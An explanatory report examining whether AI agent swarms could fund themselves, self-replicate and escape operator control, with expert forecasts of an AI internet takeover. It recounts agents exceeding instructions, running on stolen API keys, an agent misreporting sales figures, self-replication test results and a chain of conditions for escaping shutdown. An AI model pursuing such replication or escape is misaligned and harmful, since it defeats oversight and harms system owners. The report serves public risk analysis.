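The law gives outsiders only limited help in learning about such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on DseWiki, but would not say when. Even a prompt report to the Commission would not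 necessarily have reached the public or the wiki's owner.

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported activity by agents that it attributes to OpenAI (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). The agents edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool, apparently without success, and sent millions of requests to the foundation's servers. Wikimedia discovered the activity itself, while OpenAI apparently learned from outsiders what its agents had been doing, according to Januschewsky.

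## Whether agents can get accounts, money and computing power

OpenAI paid for the agents on DseWiki, but a swarm without an operator would have to cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on this possibility, describes today's agents as dependent on computing power and tools that a person provides. An agent would need money to get these for itself, and it would usually need an account to sell anything, receive payment or rent a server.

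### Banks and shops that turn agents away

Meta's personal assistant Muse topped the app download charts in September 2026, and some people gave agents like it their bank passwords. The banks responded within weeks. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup block outside agents that log in as the customer. Wells Fargo doesn't block them, but under its terms from 24 November, customers are responsible for whatever their agents do. All four banks still let approved services read information such as balances. JPMorgan has set no date for letting agents send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

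The banks' security concern is that an agent with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It has the same permissions, and the bank's records don't show which of the two made a payment. This concern is still mostly hypothetical. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* describes reports that some agents tried to exceed their instructions, but finds no confirmed case of a customer losing money.

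Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could move a household's spare cash into them every night. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The Stanford economist Neale Mahoney says in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that other companies block agents for a similar reason, because agents make it harder to increase revenue. Banks may go on restricting agents even after they can reliably identify them, since identification might solve the security problem but would not prevent the loss of cheap deposits.

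Many companies outside banking also block agents. Amazon and United Airlines bar them from making purchases for customers, and Delta and Yelp have blocked them too. Wajo, which sells an agent called Fo, keeps human assistants on call to finish a job when a website blocks the agent, so Fo still depends on people when it can't get access.

It is hard to know how many agents are affected. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, which is very few for a large brokerage. But Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises. Any estimate of agent traffic on the web has the same problem, because an agent using an ordinary browser and a person's login may pass for that person.

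### Identity for an agent with nobody behind it

Some companies want agents to identify themselves. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a business see when a personal agent is acting for a customer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one agent already posts under a name that labels it as a bot, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026).

A 2024 US rule would have required banks to share a customer's financial data with authorised third parties, but a court blocked its enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now rewriting the rule and has yet to decide who may act as a customer's representative. If agents qualify, banks could give them an official connection with limited permissions.

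These arrangements would mainly help agents that have an operator, because they establish whose money an agent is spending and who must pay if it makes a mistake. A swarm that had outlived its operator would have nobody to name. Better identification might make its position worse, since websites that might now mistake it for a person would be less likely to do so.

In *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS*, an OpenClaw agent that posts as klaud-0x lists what it can and can't do alone. It can write code, publish it on a free hosting service and accept cryptocurrency. It can't open a bank account, join freelance platforms or sign up with the payment company Stripe. Financial companies have to verify their customers' identities, and Stripe's check requires a real face. The list is self-reported, but it suggests that agents face the greatest obstacle where money enters the ordinary banking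 system.

Other agents get past identity checks because a person lends them an identity. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work on goals set by AI Digest, the agents held a merchandise contest. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agents received the details of a human collaborator, Adam, for the steps that required a person.

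Social media accounts seem easier to get, though agents sometimes lose them. iLands, a company that hosts agents, says more than 700 of its agents have their own X accounts. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Reddit banned one of the AI Village's agents. A swarm would also have to avoid the searches for coordinated accounts described earlier, since a platform that found one member might find the others.

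### How an agent pays for something

The simplest way for an agent to pay for things is with its operator's card. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco as an experiment by Andon Labs, started out with the company's corporate credit card. A prepaid card would work the same way but limit the possible loss to its balance. In both cases, the card belongs to a person or company that has passed an identity check.

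A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret key that authorises payments, so an agent can create one for itself, and anyone can then send it money. Agents often use stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Protocols such as x402 build these payments into ordinary web requests. When an agent requests data, the server replies with a price. The agent's software pays and repeats the request, and the server returns the data. This allows charges of a fraction of a cent per request, which would be impractical with most cards.

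Such payments can work. In *My AI Agent Bought My Own Digital Product*, Seslow (2026) describes asking an agent in March to buy one of his products with real money. The agent found the product, created an order and paid. But Seslow owned both the agent and the shop, so the purchase tested the payment mechanism, not whether a stranger would trade with an agent.

It is much less clear how often agents use these systems without a person's approval. One company told 404 Media that its agents have wallets, get paid and pay for things without human approval, but this was a sales pitch. Osmonbekov (2026) reports the more cautious view that agents can't yet participate fully in the online economy because nobody has solved payments and liability. An agent can send money quite easily, but a business also needs to know who is liable for a disputed purchase.

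Agents could also pay people to do what they can't. RentAHuman is a website where agents are supposed to hire people for tasks in the physical world. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered his time there for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, and he then applied for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and sent ten messages in a day when he hesitated. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task he had found was advertising for an AI start-up. People probably initiated most of those jobs, since agents have no obvious reason of their own to advertise start-ups.

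### Two shops

The best-documented business trials gave agents a shop, some money and a good deal of help. The others asked agents to find customers online.

| Trial | Period | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Reported in December 2025 | Purchases, deliveries, restocking and help with bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | April to September 2026 | A lease, permits, legal employment of staff and $100,000 | Budget down by almost $40,000 |
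| AI Village merchandise contest | Ended July 2025 | Details for identity checks | $126 profit for the winner |
| AI Village fundraiser | Spring 2026 | An audience and the donations | $510 for charity |
| Kudzu | August 2026 | A laptop and $147.17 of computing | No income |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a version of Claude, called Claudius, that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had weeks with a negative profit margin anymore.

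Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another agent named Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and understated the remaining gap by about $64. Anthropic suspects the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

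Written procedures helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making a customer an offer. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly different from Claudius's.

People still did much of the work, including delivering goods and stocking shelves. Claudius had to ask a person before making a purchase because Anthropic hadn't given it access to a payment interface. Employees also stopped the agents from agreeing to an illegal contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, and from hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models. The trial therefore shows that an agent with enough support can price and sell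 goods at a profit, but not that it could cover all its own costs.

The customers were also mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom had tired of trying to trick Claudius by the later months. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an AI-run vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory. A swarm selling to strangers would face such manipulation every day, and if its agents shared a weakness, a trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

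Andon Market was a harder test because it had to attract members of the public. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired staff and planned their shifts. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and is the staff's legal employer, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, then got an employee to come in at the last minute. Andon Labs later had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

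etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports the results after about five months. The shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. The AI alone had cost about $20,000. Even with free premises, free stock and unpaid staff, the shop would only have broken even.

The real loss was probably larger than the fall in the budget. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, or $37,500 over five months. Adding the cost of the AI would bring this to $57,500. If Luna put all the shop's income back into the budget, it had spent about $60,000 in total, which would leave only $2,500 for five months of stock, wages and decorating. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of these costs separately. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but it took in only about $130.

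Some of this was bad judgement, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and some reflects how hard it is to run a small shop in an expensive city. Andon Labs had said at the start that it did not expect the business to make much money. A swarm on the internet would not need to pay for rent or shop assistants, but it would still have to pay for its models, which in this trial cost as much as the shop's total sales.

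### Agents told to earn their keep

Agents that sell only online have much lower costs, but most of them have found hardly any customers. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email that Kudzu, an agent running on a laptop, sent to 404 Media in August 2026. Kudzu had earned nothing, and its creator had spent $147.17 on computing, though these figures are the agent's own. Kudzu wrote that "six markets priced my labor at zero" because other software already did the same things for free. Koebler treats the email as one example of a growing amount of spam.

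Kudzu's explanation is still plausible. A customer who wants an article or a simple program can ask a chatbot directly, so an agent selling the same output competes with the model it runs on. To charge more, it would need something the model doesn't provide, such as a good reputation, unusual data or an existing audience. Those take time to build and usually depend on accounts that an agent may not be able to open or keep.

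Agents from iLands have the same problem. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents asking *Futurism* for paid work. One agent, Yun, had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and its listing had received no orders in 26 days. It wrote that each action used up part of its token budget, so it had to find work to survive. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. An appeal to pity is easy for an agent to send and might earn more than its work does, but Yun's emails had apparently not brought in even $20. klaud-0x had also earned nothing when it described its business, while its owner was paying $110 a month for its subscription.

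The AI Village shows how much depends on people paying attention. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise contest with a profit of $126. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by another model, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales by cutting its prices and that Gemini never managed to list a product.

The agents' charity fundraisers brought in about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along. In 2025, human visitors could talk to the agents in the project's chat and help them, and these visitors gave most of the money. By 2026, only agents could write in the chat. The 2026 total is therefore better evidence of what the agents could do without help, though the novelty of an AI fundraiser had also worn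 off.

The 2026 agents also did most of their promotion on sites for other agents. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Probably few of its readers there had money to give, and even a large number of agents makes a poor market unless their owners let them spend.

In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner of an agent called Earendel reports that it reached its goal of earning $750 for a computer. On its first day, the agent published a free collection of prompts, which 43 people downloaded and one person paid $3.55 for. On the second day, the owner wrote a Reddit post about the experiment that got more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose to 156. The account is unverified, and buyers may have been paying more for the story than for the prompts. If so, only the first few agents could earn money this way.

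### What a thousand agents would have to earn

A simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. The figures below are an illustration, not measurements from a real swarm.

An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and messages each time would read 960,000 tokens a day (48 × 20,000). At $2 per million tokens, that would cost $1.92 a day. A thousand such agents would cost $1,920 a day, or about $700,000 a year. This doesn't include the cost of the text they write, the tools they use or the work they repeat after a failure.

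The winning shop in the AI Village's contest made enough profit to run these thousand agents for about an hour and a half. The $510 from the 2026 fundraiser would run them for a little over six hours. If only one agent in a hundred found paying work, each of those ten would need to make $192 a day in profit to support the rest.

The result depends heavily on how much each agent reads. At the same price, the earlier figures for OpenClaw's heartbeat imply that an agent that starts afresh with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens would cost 19 to 48 cents a day, while one that reloads a full history of about 100,000 tokens would cost $9.60. A swarm could save money by letting most of its agents sleep, but it would then get less work done.

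An agent doing real work can cost far more than one that only wakes up and reads. Luna's bill of about $20,000 over five months is roughly $130 a day, or about 70 times the cost of one agent in the illustration. Luna used a commercial model and ran a shop around the clock, so its bill isn't typical. But a swarm doing similarly demanding work would need much more income than $1.92 a day per agent.

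Falling prices would help only agents that can earn something. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the thousand agents would need $192 a day, and several of the agents described above still couldn't have paid for themselves. Making more copies doesn't solve this either, because the bill rises in proportion to the number of agents while the number of people who want to buy prompt collections or T-shirts stays about the same.

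A swarm that relied on theft wouldn't need willing customers, but it would need a steady supply of new victims. The ARTEX agents that Amazon uncovered, for example, paid for their models with stolen API keys.

### Copying a model to another machine

A swarm that ran on its own hardware would also have to replace machines when it lost them. Researchers use the term self-replication for an AI system's ability to make a working copy of itself elsewhere. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of the skills needed for this rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI says models are currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

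Both statements can be true because the institute tests parts of the process separately. Its test set, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four broad abilities: getting resources, obtaining a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting the copy up on another computer and keeping it running there. The first five models tested succeeded at many parts of the process, but the researchers did not consider them a credible threat.

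Where possible, UK AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers, which makes the tests safer but leaves out some of the obstacles described above. A simulated bank can include an identity check, but it has no fraud department that learns from earlier attempts. The institute concludes that a model that can't do every part of replication probably can't replicate, and that one that can do every part still might not be able to do them in sequence.

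The earlier arithmetic for jobs with dependent steps applies here. If replication took four stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of any model's ability, because the chances of success at the real stages aren't independent and a model could try again.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains results only up to 2025, and public scores for newer models have been slow to appear. In April 2026, TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page had not been updated for 13 months and still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best performer, with 68%.

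Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests dangerous abilities in AI systems, published newer results in 2026. Live in the Future, a blog, lists the success rates:

| Model | Success rate | What the model copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 6% | Another model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | Another model |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | Another model |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% | Itself |
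| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | Itself |

The highest figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 setting up a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is not self-replication in the strict sense, because Claude's own weights stay with Anthropic and its hosting partners. A Qwen copy might be good enough for a swarm if it could take over Claude's goal and notes. But it would be less capable than Claude, and the Qwen models succeeded much less often in these tests. If each new copy had a one-in-three chance of producing another, the copying would usually stop after a few generations unless the agents tried repeatedly.

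The blog fits a curve to three success rates and predicts a rate of 95% by early 2027. Three points are too few to support such a precise date, and the middle one is only approximate, as the blog partly acknowledges. Still, the large rise from 6% to 81% in a year suggests that copying itself to a machine may soon be one of the easier parts of a model supporting itself, while getting lawful, lasting access to that machine remains difficult.

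### Attempts to join the parts

Some developers are trying to combine all these abilities. TBPN Digest (2026) describes Conway, free software by a developer named Wen that gives an agent a wallet with stablecoins. The agent, which Wen calls an "automaton", can use the money to rent computing power, buy web addresses and pay for its language model without a person approving each step. It can also change its own code and switch to a newer model. Wen wants it to earn enough to cover its own running costs.

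Conway does more to solve the technical problem of how an agent pays for services than the economic problem of how it earns money. An agent with a funded wallet can probably keep itself running until the money is gone, because the services it needs will accept its payments. This makes it independent of its operator's daily attention, unlike most agents. But it supports itself only when its income regularly exceeds its bills, and Wen's design doesn't supply the customers who would provide that income.

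The strongest claim of success is also one of the least reliable. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, nicknamed Sami, was supposedly still running five months later, supporting itself much as a freelancer would. Enterprise DNA sells AI products and training, and it warns that the methods haven't been peer-reviewed.

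If the story is true, Sami would be an important exception to the failures described above. Confirming it would require records showing who paid Sami, whether those customers knew about the experiment, and who owned the accounts it used. Six hundred dollars would also pay to run the agent in the illustration for about ten months, so an agent could last five months by doing very little. Even if the story is true, only one of the six agents lasted, and it was not part of a swarm.

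No well-documented system has yet got its own accounts, covered its costs and replaced its computing power without an operator. Among the better-documented cases, the ARTEX campaign that ran on stolen API keys came closest. But it still had operators, and the keys gave its agents access only to models, not to servers or anything else they needed. Because the agents got that far by stealing, a self-supporting swarm might well appear among criminals before anyone builds a profitable one that obeys the law.

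## How soon experts expect autonomous swarms

No well-documented swarm has yet supported itself, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September 2026 that a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet within a year. Some experts call that far-fetched, while others say dangerous swarms are already possible. These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of swarm. One kind sways public opinion for an operator, another breaks into computers for criminals, and a third would keep itself running with no operator. Someone could reasonably believe that the first is possible now and the third is decades away.

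### Influence swarms

Filippo Menczer, whose group found the fox8 botnet, gives the earliest estimate. In Salon, he says he and his colleagues believe current technology already lets malicious organisations deploy large numbers of autonomous, coordinated agents on several platforms. His reasons are that models have improved since fox8, operators can remove the safeguards from open models, and platforms have cut back moderation and pay for engaging content whether or not it is real.

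Menczer thinks defences have become weaker, so he doesn't assume they will stay the same. He also claims that swarm tactics are already in use, but this is less certain because none of the known persona networks clearly qualifies as a swarm. That claim would look doubtful if a platform searched its full records and found only fleets and scripted botnets, though the technology might still allow a swarm. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues say the harm depends on platforms' policies, rather than predicting when it will occur.

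### Criminal swarms

Criminals already run small swarms against single targets, so forecasts about swarms mostly concern scale. Wilson (2026), in *What happened in Black October?*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that hackers are highly likely to use AI over the next two years to attack critical infrastructure faster and on a far larger scale. The warning covers any use of AI, so it could prove right even if none of the attacks involve swarms.

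Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel believes persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today". They would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. The ConnectWise attack gives this some support, although nobody knows whether agents stole the credentials that made it possible. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals (Associated Press, via ABC News). But that firm already had access to its customers' machines, which an attacker would first have to gain.

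In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Kevin Hamlen, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, says he doesn't expect the danger until criminals have enough dedicated computing power for long enough. The Cairn campaign suggests that computing capacity is a bigger obstacle than money. At about $4 per site, attacking a million sites would cost about $4 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. But if each attempt took 23 hours, finishing in a month would require about 32,000 simultaneous attacks, each with several agents. A provider would probably notice a new customer using that much capacity, though an attacker might spread the work among many stolen accounts.

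The most carefully defined forecast concerns worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit", which spreads through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker a high level of control. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029.

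Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look late, because the survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos model made large advances in developing exploits. Each round also had only 17 to 21 respondents. If hackers could widely get such help, the respondents' median estimate of worm damage in 2026 was two to five times higher, at tens of billions of dollars.

Halstead and Righetti distinguish the ability to launch a worm from an actual attack. They estimate separately how many people could launch one, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do, and they also consider defences. Respondents thought that giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with a new AI model would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. But a worm of this kind may contain no AI agents, because it can spread as ordinary software once an AI has helped a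 person write it.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months (mid-March to mid-September 2027) "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet". It would use a persistent botnet, a lasting network of hijacked devices, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

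The main conditions in Amodei's statement are that "such a swarm" would be more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face and similarly misaligned. He describes what it could do but gives no probability that anyone will build it or that it will act. In June, he had written only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" biological ones.

He gives two reasons for the greater urgency. He says AI has advanced much faster since the summer because models increasingly help build their successors. The July attack also convinced him that agents can attack targets nobody gave them and sacrifice themselves for the group. He calls them a "fanatically devoted collective", a stronger claim about their motives than the investigators' evidence supports.

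The larger gap is between that attack and a botnet. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computing power throughout, so they did not show that they could keep running on other people's machines while the owners tried to remove them. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few details about how a takeover would happen. The forecast also does not account for what defenders could do with better models in the same six to twelve months.

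Amodei's damage figure of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is easier to believe than a takeover of most of the internet, because a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling that much of it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, cost about $10 billion, and that a worst-case version might have cost around $100 billion. Amodei's figure is at least twice that worst-case estimate.

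His record gives some reason to trust his predictions of what AI will be able to do. In early 2025, he said AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, and Fortune (2026) considers this largely true of Anthropic itself. Fortune also says he has been less accurate in predicting how AI will affect the world. His swarm forecast depends on both kinds of prediction, because a lasting botnet requires more than a model that can break into devices.

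### Anthropic's interest in the warning

Anthropic is preparing to go public and, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), wants a $2 trillion valuation. A warning that AI may soon be able to seize the internet also advertises how powerful AI is. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) notes that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype.

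Amodei's proposed remedies could also help his company. He wants the US government to let leading AI companies agree on limits on the pace of progress, which competition law might otherwise forbid. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects this to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within 48 hours, but they have similar interests, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

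On the other hand, a real slowdown would cost Anthropic money, and outside evaluators with access to its offices could embarrass it. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators whatever its competitors do, but it has not promised to slow down alone. These interests are a reason to check the forecast against outside evidence, but they don't make it wrong.

### A slower route through cheap devices

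Anthropic published some evidence a month later. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which agents tried to copy models across a simplified network of internet-connected devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many individual tasks but couldn't reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic expects that these models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

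Small models matter because cheap devices can run them. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly. GLM-5.2, which is not a small model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. Anthropic had removed some security measures that a real network would have.

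Slow copying can still produce a large botnet. Suppose each copy of a model occupies 15 boxes and makes another copy every five days. Starting from one copy, 17 doublings would take 85 days and produce about 131,000 copies on nearly two million boxes. That is slightly more than the 1.8 million devices in Kimwolf, a conventional botnet discovered in 2025. This illustration assumes that no copy fails and that insecure boxes never run out. The botnet would shrink if owners and network providers removed copies fast enough that each made fewer than one new copy on average. They would not have to find every copy, but they might have to keep removing them for years.

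Outside experts mostly find self-replication plausible but disagree about how much it matters. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, says he would have picked summer 2027 as the time to be really worried. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects models that can self-replicate. He thinks they will make botnets cheaper to build rather than do anything new, and points out that the devices in Anthropic's test were trivial to break into.

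Ciaran Martin, former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed.

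### Aguirre's chain of conditions

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the technology-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press how a swarm could escape its operator without first taking over the internet. His scenario, which works only if each condition holds, starts with an agent that is willing to break rules and finds a way to run on an outside company's hardware. Nobody can then unplug it, because it either pays its own bills or uses computing power whose owner hasn't noticed. It spreads by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

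| Condition | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks its restrictions to reach a goal | OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 |
| Its model runs on hardware that its maker doesn't control | Open-weight models have copied themselves in tests; none of the cases above shows a closed model doing so |
| It pays, or the people who pay don't notice | Agents have used stolen API keys and funded wallets, but people set up both arrangements |
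| It spreads to more hardware or finds more money | Agents have broken into many systems, but have copied models between machines only in tests |
| Nobody can shut it down | No case yet |

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because an agent that rents a server still depends on the company that hosts its model. To end that dependence, the agent would have to steal the model's weights or hand over to an open-weight model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an innovation specialist, who calls the copying in one study "more a worm with a planner attached". That description seems fair, but such a worm may be enough for Aguirre's scenario if the planner can keep it funded or hidden.

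Aguirre infers a danger from separate capabilities, and his scenario gives no date or probability. The most important new evidence for that scenario would be an agent that stayed on outside hardware for weeks after its operator had tried to stop it.

### Why many experts doubt a takeover

Vishal Misra, who also disputes that the July agents went rogue, told CBS News that the internet has "no central switch to flip". He said it connects billions of devices through millions of routers from different makers, with different operating systems, and can survive the loss of any part. Even Kimwolf held fewer than one in a thousand of those devices, assuming there are at least two billion.

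This is a strong argument against agents taking control of the entire internet, but a weaker one against them doing serious harm. Different devices can share the same software, as the flaws in PHP showed. Variety also protects less if agents can work out how to attack unfamiliar devices themselves. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, ran on several kinds of device, though Bailey says people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. AI could do that work. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet.

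John Thickstun of Cornell University considers a takeover unlikely anytime soon because the smartest current models need huge data centres, and few places could host them. Anthropic's tests with TV boxes partly counter his argument, since a swarm might use smaller models, but they don't show that a model small and slow enough for such devices could defeat well-defended targets. Thickstun's argument would weaken if small models caught up with today's best, and Amodei's would weaken if small models stopped improving.

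Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, sees AI swarms as being on a "leash" that older botnets never had, because attackers must either depend on a commercial provider or pay for their own computing power. The campaign that ran on stolen API keys avoided this constraint for about a month before Amazon disrupted it. Hijacked devices could weaken the constraint further if enough of them can run a useful model.

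Some sceptics also expect defences to improve along with attacks. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) imagines people releasing protective agents that act like white blood cells, although he expects some hostile agents to survive beyond human control. A large company could probably adopt such defences quickly, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to update their software, so they may be the last to benefit.

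### What would prove the forecasts wrong

Few of these forecasters say exactly what would prove them wrong. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, asks what "take over" would mean in practice. It could mean controlling most devices, interrupting most traffic, or being impossible to remove. The table lists a possible test for each position.

| Forecast | Date | What would count against it |
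|---|---|---|
| Menczer: operators can run influence swarms | Now | Well-funded attempts repeatedly fail to keep accounts coordinated without constant human direction |
| National Cyber Security Centre: faster, larger AI attacks on infrastructure | By November 2028 | Such attacks are no faster or larger by then |
| Halstead and Righetti's respondents: widespread help with elite exploits | 2029 or 2031 | A controlled study meets their threshold earlier, or models still fall short of it after 2031 |
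| Anthropic: small models could replicate on their own | End of 2026 | Small models still fail the full test in January 2027 |
| Amodei: a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | The best models can't hold a realistic, defended test network by September 2027 |
| Thickstun: a takeover is unlikely soon | None given | A swarm keeps spreading on outside hardware despite serious efforts to remove it |

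Tests on isolated networks with working defences would be a better check on Amodei's prediction than whether a takeover happens in 2027, particularly if independent researchers ran them before the deadline and agreed beforehand on what a takeover means. A year without a takeover would not by itself refute him, because a swarm could be capable of one without anyone starting it, and companies might have slowed down as he asked. A single large botnet would not prove him right either, since people have built those for years without AI.
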